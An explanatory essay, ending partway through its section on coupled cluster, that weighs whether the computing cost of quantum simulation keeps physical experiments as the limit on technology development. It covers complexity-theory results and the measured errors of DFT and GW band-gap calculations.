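# Whether simulation can speed up technology development when the physics is expensive to compute

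## The argument from computing cost

Computer simulation means computing how a physical system behaves, from equations or from a model fitted to data, instead of measuring the system. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using it just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and it has since spread to materials science, engineering, climate science and medicine. A typical physics simulation divides space and time into small pieces and computes an approximate solution, piece by piece, to equations that nobody can solve on paper.

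Some people who forecast the effects of advanced AI expect simulation to make technology development much faster. They think a capable enough system could work out new materials, drugs and machines on a computer and build little besides the finished design. Critics answer that simulating matter accurately takes too much computation, so physical testing will continue to limit the pace of development, however fast AI can think.

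### What simulation does in a development cycle

Developers of a technology usually repeat a cycle in which they propose a design, calculate how it should behave, build it, test it and revise it. For example, a team developing a new material for solar cells needs a particular band gap, which is the range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have, because the gap determines which light the cell absorbs. The team proposes a compound, estimates its band gap by calculation, makes a sample and measures the actual gap. It then uses the difference between the two values to guide its next proposal.

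Simulation can do three jobs in this loop, and they require very different levels of accuracy. Replacing a test requires the most. If the team relies on the computed gap instead of measuring it, any error carries over into the product, so the team needs good reason to think the error is small.

Choosing which test to run is much easier. In a process called screening, researchers use a rough calculation of an easy property to discard most of the candidates and a more demanding calculation to narrow the rest, so the laboratory makes only the few that remain. Suppose that 10 compounds out of 1,000 would work. Testing at random takes about 100 samples per success. If a crude calculation cuts the list to 100 and keeps 8 of the 10 good compounds, the laboratory needs only 12 or 13 samples per success, even though the calculation rejected 2 good compounds and kept 92 bad ones.

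Simulation can also explain a result after the test. Researchers check that a model reproduces what they have measured, then use it to study what is hard to measure, such as the paths by which stray atoms move through a crystal and contaminate it. This saves no tests in the current round of development, but it may improve the next proposal.

### Why a simulation can be wrong

A simulation can miss the real value because its equations are wrong, because the computer solves them only approximately, or because the person running it lacks facts about the actual object. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) illustrates all three with a simple example, a bowling ball dropped from a tower. The tower is only 60 metres high, but someone wants to know how long a fall from 100 metres would take. The model assumes constant acceleration *g*, so a fall from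 height *h* takes √(2*h*/*g*) seconds.

The equation leaves out air friction, which hardly matters for a bowling ball but would matter for a basketball. Solving it adds almost no error, because a formula gives the answer. Most equations of practical interest have no such formula, so a computer has to solve them on a finite grid of points. If the grid is too coarse, the answer is wrong even when the equation is right. The missing fact is the value of *g*, which the committee supposes is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. That range puts the 100-metre fall anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. Five timed drops from 10 to 50 metres narrow the range, and a sixth, from 60 metres, checks the result.

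That sixth drop is a validation experiment, which checks a simulation against measurements of the real system. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) ties validation to the model's intended use. A simulation of a metal rod striking a plate might predict the depth of the hole to within a couple of millimetres, which is accurate enough for some purposes, but be useless for predicting the fine structure of the metal afterwards.

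NASA calls the range of inputs over which a model agrees with measurements the domain of validation. Outside it, past agreement is much weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because new conditions may bring in effects that the model omits. The National Research Council adds that when a problem has many parameters, virtually every new case lies outside the region that the measurements enclose. This is a particular problem for simulating new technology, since a really new design will often fall outside the tested range.

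More computing power reduces some of these errors but not others. A finer grid shrinks the error of solution, but it cannot correct for air friction left out of the model or supply the value of *g*. Virginia Tech's *Uncertainty Quantification* pairs each source of error with its own remedy: validation for the form of the model, checks on the numerical solution for approximation error, and, for uncertain inputs, calculations of how far they shift the result. Even with a perfect solution of the Schrödinger equation, the quantum-mechanical equation that governs electrons in matter, nobody could calculate the band gap of a particular lump of silicon without knowing its impurities, its temperature and whether it was crystalline. For a bridge, the unknowns include the loads it will carry.

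Wrong equations can be hard to distinguish from approximate solutions, and the argument from computing cost depends on the cases where they are. In the rod-and-plate case, as the National Research Council explains, the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy are close to certain, but the analyst also treats the metal as a fluid and ignores its strength, an assumption that holds over a far narrower range than the laws do. Similarly, when quantum chemists lack the computing power to solve the exact equation, they solve one that needs less computation, so the shortage of computing power causes an error in the equations.

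### Exponential and polynomial cost

How severe that shortage is depends on how cost grows with the size of the system. Exponential cost is multiplied by a fixed factor for each unit added, where a unit might be one more electron. Polynomial cost grows as a fixed power of the size, such as the cube. The two can start out level and then separate very quickly:

| Units in the system | Steps, if each added unit doubles the cost | Steps, if cost grows as the cube |
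| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 27,000 |
| 50 | about 1 million billion | 125,000 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 1 million |

Faster computers help little when the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the system. Computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and in his 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates that computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since then. If the computation required doubles with each added unit, a trillionfold gain allows 40 more units. If it grows with the cube of the system's size, the same gain allows a system 10,000 times larger.

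A calculation whose running time grows polynomially with the number of electrons can still take too long to be practical. If the time grows as the cube of that number, a calculation that takes one minute for 100 electrons takes about 17 hours for 1,000 and nearly two years for 10,000.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to Naam, Gwern points out that growth rates of this kind usually describe the worst case and an exactly optimal answer, and that they ignore how fast a given program runs on a given machine. His example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, which is very hard to solve exactly in general. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities whose length was within 0.0474% of the optimum. Nothing guarantees that chemistry allows such good approximations, but the example shows that exponential growth in the worst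 case does not necessarily make a computation useless in practice.

### The four premises

Put in full, the case for experiments setting the pace runs as follows:

1. The cost of an exact quantum simulation grows exponentially with the size of the system.
2. Exact simulation of useful systems is therefore out of reach.
3. Experiments therefore remain necessary.
4. Research therefore runs at the speed of experiments.

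Naam asserts the premises about exponential cost and reach. He writes that modelling atoms and molecules exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is so intractable beyond a few electrons that "no one bothers". In a follow-up post, which Gwern quotes, he explicitly calls modelling quantum systems an exponential problem. He adds that approximate methods run faster but may give wrong answers.

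He uses chemistry as an analogy for the difficulty of designing a more intelligent AI, and does not claim that research moves at the speed of experiments. He calculates that if this difficulty grew as the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next step would add 19%, and the gains would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. This calculation has no bearing on how many samples a materials laboratory must make.

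The computational physicist who writes under the name titotal takes the argument further in an essay that uses the band gap as its main example. titotal asserts that the computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons, and concludes that such calculations are hopeless for real materials. Fully describing the joint state of even a few dozen electrons would take more memory than any conceivable computer could have. titotal also argues that the approximations physicists can compute are not good enough, because none can guarantee the band gap of an arbitrary material to within 1%, a point Naam makes only in passing. titotal concludes that experiments are still necessary and slow the work down by an amount that depends on how many there are and how long each one takes, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise. titotal leaves open that machine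 learning might yield better approximations and that quantum computers might help with some problems.

The argument needs the added claim about approximations, because experiments aren't necessary just because exact simulation is out of reach. An approximate answer is good enough whenever its error is smaller than the margin the designer needs. But a guarantee of 1% for every possible material is a strict standard. A team screening compounds can accept a much looser one, while a team that wants to skip measurement altogether may need something close to it.

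Other writers reach the last two premises without relying on quantum mechanics. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, that experiments on living things take days, months or years however intelligent the experimenter is. He argued that simulating a cell at high speed would not remove this delay, because researchers would have to test the model against real cells, which live at their own rate. His argument is strong where every new design needs its own slow validation, but weaker where one set of measurements can support many designs.

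In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025), a turbulence researcher, similarly argues that an AI system might design drug candidates in hours, but synthesis and trials in mice and humans would still take years. Duraisamy adds that a new aircraft would still need prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests and regulators' approval. Several of these delays would remain even if simulation were accurate and needed little computing, so the fourth premise could be true for reasons unrelated to the amount of computing that simulation requires.

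Dsouza (2026) combines the two lines of thought in *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*. According to the paper, simulation at useful fidelity can be "brutally expensive", and even when it costs less than the experiment, it relies on the simulator's assumptions, which may limit what anyone can discover with it.

Testing can be slow even when it is done entirely on computers. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly rebuttal of Naam, imagines an AI that tries 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each taking 12 hours to train and check. Run one after another, these tests would take 1.4 years. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that experiments limit speed somewhat but expect better reasoning to make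 many of them unnecessary.

### The counterexample, and the evidence that could settle it

Engineers routinely design bridges and aircraft by calculation, without solving the Schrödinger equation for any part of them. Naam grants that they can simulate bridges, cars and buildings quite accurately without simulating every molecule.

This calls into question the step from "exact simulation is out of reach" to "experiments remain necessary", not the claim that the computation required grows exponentially. Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how required computation grows, provides evidence about the exponential claim, but a worst-case proof doesn't establish whether the molecules chemists care about are among the worst cases. Scaling experiments are better evidence for that, because in them chemists measure how much more computation they need to reach a fixed accuracy as a difficult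 molecule gets larger.

Comparisons of computed with measured values show how much error designers accept when they use a method that is feasible to compute, and so whether the lack of an exact one matters. Laboratory tests of computed candidates are more direct evidence about the need for experiments, because the share of candidates that work determines how many samples a laboratory still has to make. The record of bridges, of wind-tunnel testing at companies such as Boeing, and of virtual prototypes (computer models of whole products that engineers test in place of physical ones) is evidence about both the need for experiments and the speed of research. If engineers drop many physical tests and development programmes still take just as long, then something other than testing was limiting the speed of development.

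## Why the exact quantum calculation grows exponentially

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the difficulty lay only in equations "too complex to be solved". O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*, quote the remark on the way to a theorem about how hard those equations are. For a molecule, the equation in question is the many-electron Schrödinger equation:

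HΨ = EΨ

Ψ, the wavefunction, is the joint state of all the electrons. It assigns a number to every possible arrangement of them in space, and the squared size of that number gives the probability of finding them arranged that way. E is the energy. Chemists mostly want the lowest E for which the equation has a solution, the ground-state energy, because differences between ground-state energies determine which molecules are stable and how much energy a reaction releases. H, the Hamiltonian, adds up the sources of energy:

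H = −½ Σ ∇ᵢ² + Σ V(rᵢ) + ½ Σ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ|

The first sum is the energy of motion of each electron *i*. The second is the pull of the nuclei on an electron at position rᵢ. Chemists usually treat the nuclei as fixed points because they are thousands of times heavier than electrons. The third sum is the repulsion between every pair of electrons, with a factor of one half because the sum counts each pair twice.

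Without the third sum, every term would involve a single electron, so a computer could solve for the electrons one at a time and combine the results. Repulsion prevents this because an electron's energy at any point depends on where all the others are. In a helium atom, finding one electron to the left of the nucleus makes it more likely that the other is on the right. A product of two one-electron functions cannot represent this, because it gives the second electron the same chance of being at a given point wherever the first one is. The Hartree-Fock method, the simplest approximation in common use, has each electron respond only to the average positions of the others, so it misses most of this avoidance.

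### Counting the numbers in the joint state

A computer can store Ψ by dividing space into a grid with *K* points along each of three dimensions, or *K*³ points in all. One electron needs *K*³ numbers, one for each point where it could be. Two electrons need a number for every pair of points, which is *K*³ × *K*³ = *K*⁶ numbers. Each further electron multiplies the total by *K*³, so *N* electrons need *K*^(3*N*) numbers.

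titotal works this out for common salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, and even a very coarse grid with 10 points per dimension gives 10⁸⁴ numbers. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the electrons did not repel one another, 28 tables of 1,000 numbers each would be enough. Doubling the grid to 20 points per dimension would multiply the count for the interacting electrons by 2⁸⁴, or about 10²⁵.

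The raw count is too high because electrons are identical. Swapping two of them only flips the sign of Ψ, so one entry fixes the entries for every reordering of the same positions. The count also leaves out spin, a property of each electron with two possible values, up and down. Allowing for both, the number of independent entries for salt is the number of ways to choose 28 out of 2,000 combinations of place and spin, or about 7 × 10⁶². That is 21 orders of magnitude fewer than the raw count, but still far too many to store.

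Chemists do much better by replacing grid points with orbitals. Each orbital is a function that describes where one electron might be, and it already has roughly the right shape for the molecule. An orbital holds at most one spin-up and one spin-down electron. A configuration is one way of placing the electrons in the orbitals. Within the chosen set of orbitals, the exact state is a weighted sum of all the configurations.

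Consider 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, the size of one widely studied model of the iron-molybdenum cofactor, a metal cluster in the enzyme that bacteria use to fix nitrogen. With 58 electrons spin-up and 55 spin-down, the number of configurations is

binomial(76, 58) × binomial(76, 55) ≈ (1.3 × 10¹⁷) × (2.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 3.6 × 10³⁵

where binomial(76, 58) is the number of ways to choose which 58 of the 76 orbitals have a spin-up electron. On the 10-point grid, the same 113 electrons would have needed 10³³⁹ numbers. Orbitals therefore remove about 300 zeros, but the count still grows exponentially when a larger molecule brings more electrons and more orbitals. If the two numbers are equal and half the electrons have each spin, adding one electron and one orbital multiplies the count by almost four:

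| Electrons and orbitals | Configurations | Memory, at 8 bytes per number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 63,504 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 20 | 34 billion | 270 gigabytes |
| 30 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 190 million gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.9 × 10²² | 150 trillion gigabytes |

Chemistry depends on small differences between large energies, so a rough answer is not good enough. *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure* (Whitfield, Love and Aspuru-Guzik, 2012) compares the electronic energy of a carbon atom, about 37.8 hartrees (the natural unit of energy for electrons), with that of a carbon-hydrogen bond, 0.16 hartrees. Chemical accuracy means an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or about 0.0016 hartrees. A method that got 99.9% of the carbon atom's energy right would still have an error more than 20 times too large.

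These counts measure how many numbers it takes to write down the whole joint state, but they do not prove that every method of finding the energy needs that many. If the electrons did not interact, their joint state would have just as many entries, but 28 small tables would determine them all. The joint state of interacting electrons might also have a short description, though a less obvious one. Counting cannot rule this out, so an argument that no such shortcut exists has to come from complexity theory.

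### What the hardness theorems assume

Complexity theorists usually classify a problem by its worst case, meaning the most difficult inputs of each size. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, in which a quantum computer does the checking and the proposed solution may be a quantum state. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

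These classes cover yes-or-no questions, so theorists ask whether the ground-state energy is below some value *a* or above a slightly higher value *b*, with a promise that it is not in between. Whitfield and colleagues compare this promise to a lab instructor's guarantee that no sample's heat capacity is so close to the cut-off that students would need weeks of repeated measurements to classify it.

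The earlier of two important theorems concerns density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method. DFT works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only *K*³ numbers however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn showed in 1964 that, in principle, this loses nothing. The ground-state energy is the minimum, over all possible densities, of the sum of the density's energy in the field of the nuclei and a universal functional that is the same for every system of electrons. Anyone who could compute the universal functional quickly could avoid the exponential calculation.

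Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that computing the universal functional is QMA-hard. They started from the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a square lattice and the energy rises when two of them share a site, and added a magnetic field set separately at each site. Choosing the pattern of fields let them encode a problem about interacting spins already known to be QMA-complete. They then showed that, given the universal functional, an ordinary computer could find the minimum over densities in polynomial time. A fast way to compute the functional would therefore make every problem in QMA fast to solve, which hardly any theorist believes is possible.

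The difficulty in this proof comes entirely from the magnetic fields, and ordinary molecules are not in fields that are set separately for each atom. The theorem also requires an error that shrinks as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete point out that much lower accuracy, such as a constant error, is typically enough in practice, and that DFT is highly successful.

O'Gorman and colleagues removed the magnetic fields and studied the problem in the form that chemists give to a computer, with a fixed number of electrons and a fixed, finite set of orbitals, called a basis. They proved that this version is also QMA-complete, using a proof that encodes the hard problem in the choice of orbitals. The construction sets V to zero, so there are no nuclei, and only the restriction to the chosen orbitals keeps the electrons from drifting apart. The orbitals are sums of Gaussian (bell-shaped)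 functions, which chemists also use, but chemists pick a basis that can closely approximate the molecule's true ground state, and O'Gorman and colleagues call their own basis artificial in this respect.

Both theorems establish that no fast method handles every input of a very general kind, unless most theorists are wrong about QMA. They do not settle whether real molecules are among the difficult inputs. The Hartree-Fock method shows that a problem can be hard in general and still be solved routinely in practice. Schuch and Verstraete proved that finding the lowest Hartree-Fock energy is NP-complete, and O'Gorman and colleagues proved the same for electrons in a fixed basis, yet chemists run Hartree-Fock calculations all the time. According to Whitfield and colleagues, chemists sometimes describe the running time as growing with the cube of the number of basis functions. That description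 leaves out the difficult cases in which the calculation fails to converge and someone has to adjust it by hand. O'Gorman and colleagues do not regard their own result as a "categorical roadblock", since many practical instances of hard problems have structure that an algorithm can exploit.

### Hard problems and exponential time

"NP-hard" and "QMA-hard" describe how hard a problem is compared with other problems, while "exponential time" describes how many steps it takes to solve. Since QMA contains NP, a QMA-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and theorists expect that even quantum computers can't solve it efficiently. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems take exponential time, or even that they need more than polynomial time. That second question, P versus NP, was still open in November 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's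 *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

For 27 years theorists connected the two ideas with an assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. If so, a better algorithm might reduce *c*, but the growth would stay exponential.

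AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI published an algorithm first. Anthropic then published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal research version of its Claude model had discovered. The notation *o*(*n*) means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in Computational Complexity, gives the exponent in OpenAI's result as a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

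This function grows only slightly more slowly than *n*. Even if the constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 0.97*n*, barely better than trying everything. The actual algorithm is worse. Szeider calculated from its parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it saves nothing on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the 3-SAT solvers already in use.

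The refutation affects the argument for exponential growth more than it affects computing time in practice. An NP-complete problem now has an algorithm that takes less than exponential time, so we can no longer infer that a problem takes exponential time because it is NP-hard. The nearest replacement is a slightly weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. It rules out algorithms whose exponent grows as the input length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new algorithms do not refute this assumption and that many results based on the old hypothesis still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

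The rate of growth also varies a lot between NP-hard problems. For the travelling salesman problem with cities on a flat map, Brunner and colleagues list the bound that followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis and ruled out only algorithms substantially faster than 2^√*n*. For 100 cities, ignoring constants, 2^√*n* is about 1,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. So even while the hypothesis stood, no one could tell how fast a problem's running time grew just from knowing it was NP-hard.

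The refutation has limited consequences for quantum problems. The standard QMA-complete problem is the local Hamiltonian problem, which asks for the ground-state energy of *n* qubits (two-state quantum systems) when each term in the energy involves only a few of them. Chia, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity for Quantum Problems from Size-Preserving Circuit-to-Hamiltonian Constructions*, report that the best general algorithms take about 2ⁿ steps on an ordinary computer and 2^(*n*/2) on a quantum one. Eight months before the refutation, they proved that nobody could improve much on either figure if a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its quantum analogue were true. Both assumptions have now failed, the quantum one because a quantum computer could run the new algorithms too. Their proof therefore no longer gives a reason to think 2ⁿ is the best possible,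 but the new algorithms do not solve the local Hamiltonian problem any faster. Fortnow makes a similar point about problems within NP. Translating the general travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and the best algorithm for *n* cities still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

In *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026) examined whether the new algorithms help an ordinary computer simulate a quantum one. The algorithms can count the solutions to a formula as well as tell whether one exists, and theorists have long known how to turn the simulation of a quantum circuit into a counting problem. For a circuit of *n* qubits, the new method beats the usual simulation only if the number of operations grows more slowly than *n*√(log *n*). In the best circuits they know of for simulating electrons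 in three dimensions, that number grows at least as fast as *n*^(5/3), well above the limit. Their analysis covers how electrons move over time, which is a different task from finding a ground-state energy, but it gives no evidence that the refutation has made electronic structure faster to compute.

### How much of the first premise theory supports

The first premise is that the computing time for exact simulation grows exponentially. This follows from simple arithmetic for the method of listing every configuration, but it is a conjecture for all possible methods. Proving it would also show that P and QMA are different classes, which theorists believe but have not proved. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not establish the premise, because it would rule out polynomial time but not growth rates between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√*n*.

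The conjecture is plausible for the worst inputs. Decades of work on the local Hamiltonian problem have produced no general method much better than 2ⁿ, and a polynomial-time method would also solve every problem in NP. But the worst inputs in the electronic-structure theorems have tailor-made magnetic fields or orbitals, and O'Gorman and colleagues list the more realistic versions as open problems. When they wrote, nobody had proved that the problem stays hard when the basis is guaranteed to be good, or when the only outside force on the electrons comes from nuclei at fixed positions. The second condition describes nearly every molecule a chemist would want to simulate.

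Even if those versions were proved hard, a laboratory would not know how much work its own calculation requires. A growth rate describes what happens as inputs get larger without limit, while a drug molecule or the repeating unit of a crystal has a particular size. Whitfield and colleagues note that an algorithm with a better growth rate can be slower on small inputs. An exponential method may also be usable if each added electron multiplies the work by 1.05 instead of 4, since going from 20 electrons to 120 then multiplies the work by about 130. Complexity theory does not supply that multiplier for iron clusters or solar-cell materials, so chemists have to measure it in scaling experiments.

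## How far approximate methods miss measured values, and what they cost

Chemists and materials scientists almost always use approximate methods, most often DFT, instead of the exact calculation. The running time of these methods grows as a fixed power of the number of electrons. When DFT is not accurate enough, they turn to *GW* for band gaps or coupled cluster for the energies of molecules, both of which usually take much longer.

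### The DFT ladder

The working version of DFT dates from 1965, when Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel one another but have the same overall density. The energy then splits into four parts:

E = T + E(nuclei) + E(cloud) + E(xc)

T is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons. E(nuclei) is the energy of attraction between the nuclei and the density, and E(cloud) is the energy of repulsion the density would have if it were a static cloud of charge. A computer can calculate these three accurately. The last term, the exchange-correlation functional, corrects for the difference between the imaginary electrons and the real ones, which avoid one another. The program starts from a guessed density, solves for each imaginary electron separately, adds up a new density and repeats until the density stops changing. The running time grows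 as the cube of the number of electrons.

Nobody has a usable formula for the exact functional, and computing it is QMA-hard in general, so every practical DFT calculation contains an approximation at this point. The simplest is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats each point in space as if it lay in a uniform gas of electrons. For exchange, the part of the functional that comes from electrons of the same spin keeping apart, LDA gives

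E(x) = −¾ (6/π)^(1/3) ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) dr

where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of spin-up and spin-down electrons at each point. Better functionals correct this using more information. Some use how steeply the density changes, and others add the electrons' energy of motion at each point. Both kinds keep the cubic cost. Hybrid functionals mix in exchange calculated from the orbitals, as the Hartree-Fock method does, which raises the cost to the fourth power. Chemists call the whole sequence Jacob's ladder.

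*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares functionals from several rungs on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 test sets for molecules made mostly of main-group elements, such as carbon, oxygen and chlorine. The weighted average error was 8.35 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) for revPBE, which uses the density and its steepness. It was 5.56 for the better of two functionals that also use the energy of motion, and 3.23 for ωB97M-V, the best of four hybrids. A higher rung does not guarantee a smaller error. B3LYP, an older hybrid, had an error of 6.38, which is larger than the 5.56 achieved one rung below.

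These errors come from the functional itself, so a finer grid or a larger set of orbitals does not remove them.

### What *GW* adds, and how long it takes

DFT is especially inaccurate for band gaps. The gap is the energy needed to take an electron out of a solid, minus the energy released when the solid accepts an extra one. The energy levels of DFT's imaginary electrons do not correspond to either quantity, so a gap read from them is usually too small. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) puts the shortfall for LDA at about 50%.

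*GW* calculates the energy change when an electron is added or removed. An extra electron repels nearby electrons, which weakens its effect on those farther away. *W* is this weakened repulsion, and *G* describes how the added electron, or the hole left by a removed one, moves through the solid. Multiplying the two gives a correction to each DFT energy level. The usual forms of *GW* leave out some effects, including the attraction between an electron and a hole.

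The standard *GW* calculation takes time proportional to the fourth power of the system's size. To illustrate this, titotal supposes in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* that a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons. The first two columns of times below follow that example. The last two also start *GW* at 100 minutes but assume its running time grows more slowly with system size.

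| Electrons | LDA, cube | *GW*, fourth power | *GW*, cube | *GW*, square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years | 69 days | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years | 190 years | 1.9 years |

The example assumes that one basic step takes the same time in LDA and in *GW* (equal prefactors), so *GW* takes exactly 100 times as long for 100 electrons and 1,000 times as long for 1,000. In real programs the step times differ, so the table is a better guide to how each method's run time grows with the number of electrons than to the ratio between their run times.

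*GW* calculations can also scale better than the fourth power of system size. In *Formal O(N3) scaling GW calculations by block tensor decomposition*, Zhang, Wu and Su (2025) compressed the large tables of numbers that the method uses, which reduced the formal scaling to the cube. The computing time for their test molecules grew roughly as the square. Such methods often have larger prefactors, so they are faster only above some system size. For the crystals that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems*, that size was below 100 atoms. *StochasticGW-GPU* (2026) describes *GW* calculations for molecules of more than 10,000 atoms, which would be infeasible on titotal's assumptions.

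DFT has improved in the same way. In a large system, electrons in one region often depend very little on distant regions. Some programs use this to make the amount of computation grow only in proportion to the number of atoms. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached 100 million atoms in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*.

These gains allow larger systems, which matter for impurities, alloys and the boundaries between materials. The gains do not make the functional or *GW* more accurate. For a perfect crystal, size is often a minor problem, because the program only has to treat the smallest repeating unit. The largest unit among the 472 materials that Großmann and colleagues started from had 28 atoms.

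### Band gaps against measurement

titotal's evidence that *GW* falls short is a chart from 2006, by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, in *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*. They had developed a form of *GW* that feeds its corrected energy levels back in and repeats until the levels stop changing, so that the result no longer depends on the DFT starting point. For gallium arsenide, where the measured gap is 1.52 electronvolts (eV), LDA gave 0.21, ordinary one-shot *GW* gave 1.29 and the new method gave 1.77. From the chart, titotal reads errors of 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, all well above the 1% standard.

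The diamond figure supports a different point from titotal's, because most of the 8% error came from treating the nuclei as motionless. Diamond's measured gap is 5.5 eV, so an 8% error is about 0.44 eV. Real nuclei vibrate even at absolute zero, and van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, who left this vibration out, cite measurements showing that it lowers diamond's gap by about 0.3 eV. Großmann and colleagues give a more recent figure of about 0.4 eV. With that figure, even an exact solution for the electrons would miss the measured gap by around 7% if the nuclei were held still.

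Großmann and colleagues ran four versions of *GW* and compared them with two leading DFT functionals, HSE06 and mBJ. For the 94 materials on which they had results from every method, the average errors were:

| Method | Average error in the band gap (eV) |
| --- | --- |
| HSE06, a hybrid functional | 0.82 |
| mBJ, a functional fitted to measured band gaps | 0.58 |
| One-shot *GW* from LDA, simplified screening | 0.46 |
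| One-shot *GW*, full screening | 0.31 |
| Self-consistent *GW*, as in 2006 | 0.60 |
| Self-consistent *GW* with electron-hole attraction | 0.30 |

The self-consistent method of 2006 is less accurate than the one-shot version, although it makes one fewer approximation. LDA's gaps are too small, which leads to an overestimate of how much electrons weaken one another's repulsion. Leaving out the electron-hole attraction leads to an underestimate, and in one-shot *GW* the two errors largely cancel. Self-consistency removes only the LDA error, so the gaps come out about 15% too large. Including the attraction reduces the average error to 0.30 eV.

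Errors cancel on average, but the cancellation can fail badly for a particular material. One-shot *GW* gives silver fluoride a gap of 0.91 eV, while the measured value is about 2.8 eV. The best method also relies on cancellation to get within 3% of diamond's measured gap. Its value of 5.64 eV leaves out atomic vibration, which would lower the gap, but it also underestimates the effect of the electrons by nearly as much.

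A consistent error is less of a problem, because past measurements can be used to correct it. Dividing the 2006 result for gallium arsenide by 1.15 gives 1.54 eV, very close to the measured 1.52. The same correction lowers the titanium dioxide result from 3.78 to 3.29 eV, which is much closer to the measured 3.1 but still 6% too high.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the measurements. The dataset listed a band gap of 5.5 eV for beryllium selenide, while the best *GW* method gave 3.98. Großmann and colleagues found a later X-ray experiment that measured 3.8 eV, and concluded that the earlier team had measured a different, larger transition. For barium oxide, the dataset listed 4.8 eV, but two older experiments agree with the computed 4.07, so surface contamination may explain the higher value. Researchers can therefore use calculations to decide which measurements to repeat.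 But for copper sulphide, self-consistent *GW* gave no gap where experiments give 1.1 to 1.2 eV, probably because the simulation left out the disorder in the real crystal.

These calculations took Großmann and colleagues several million processor-hours in total, and they had to restrict the more demanding methods to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. Even then, the most accurate method produced results for only 101 of 171 materials, because the calculations for the others ran out of memory or time. The researchers also took every crystal's structure from experiment. A designer working on a material that does not exist yet would have to calculate its structure too, and errors in the structure would add to the error in the gap.

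### Coupled cluster

For the energies of molecules, chemists' usual standard is coupled cluster, which improves on the Hartree-Fock state step by step. It writes the joint state of the electrons as

Ψ = exp(T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …) Φ

Φ is the Hartree-Fock configuration. T₁ moves one electron at a time from an occupied orbital to an empty one, T₂ moves two at once, and so on. The program has to find a weight for each move. The exponential saves a great deal of work because expanding it produces terms such as ½T₂², which describes electrons avoiding each other in two separate pairs at once and needs no new weights.

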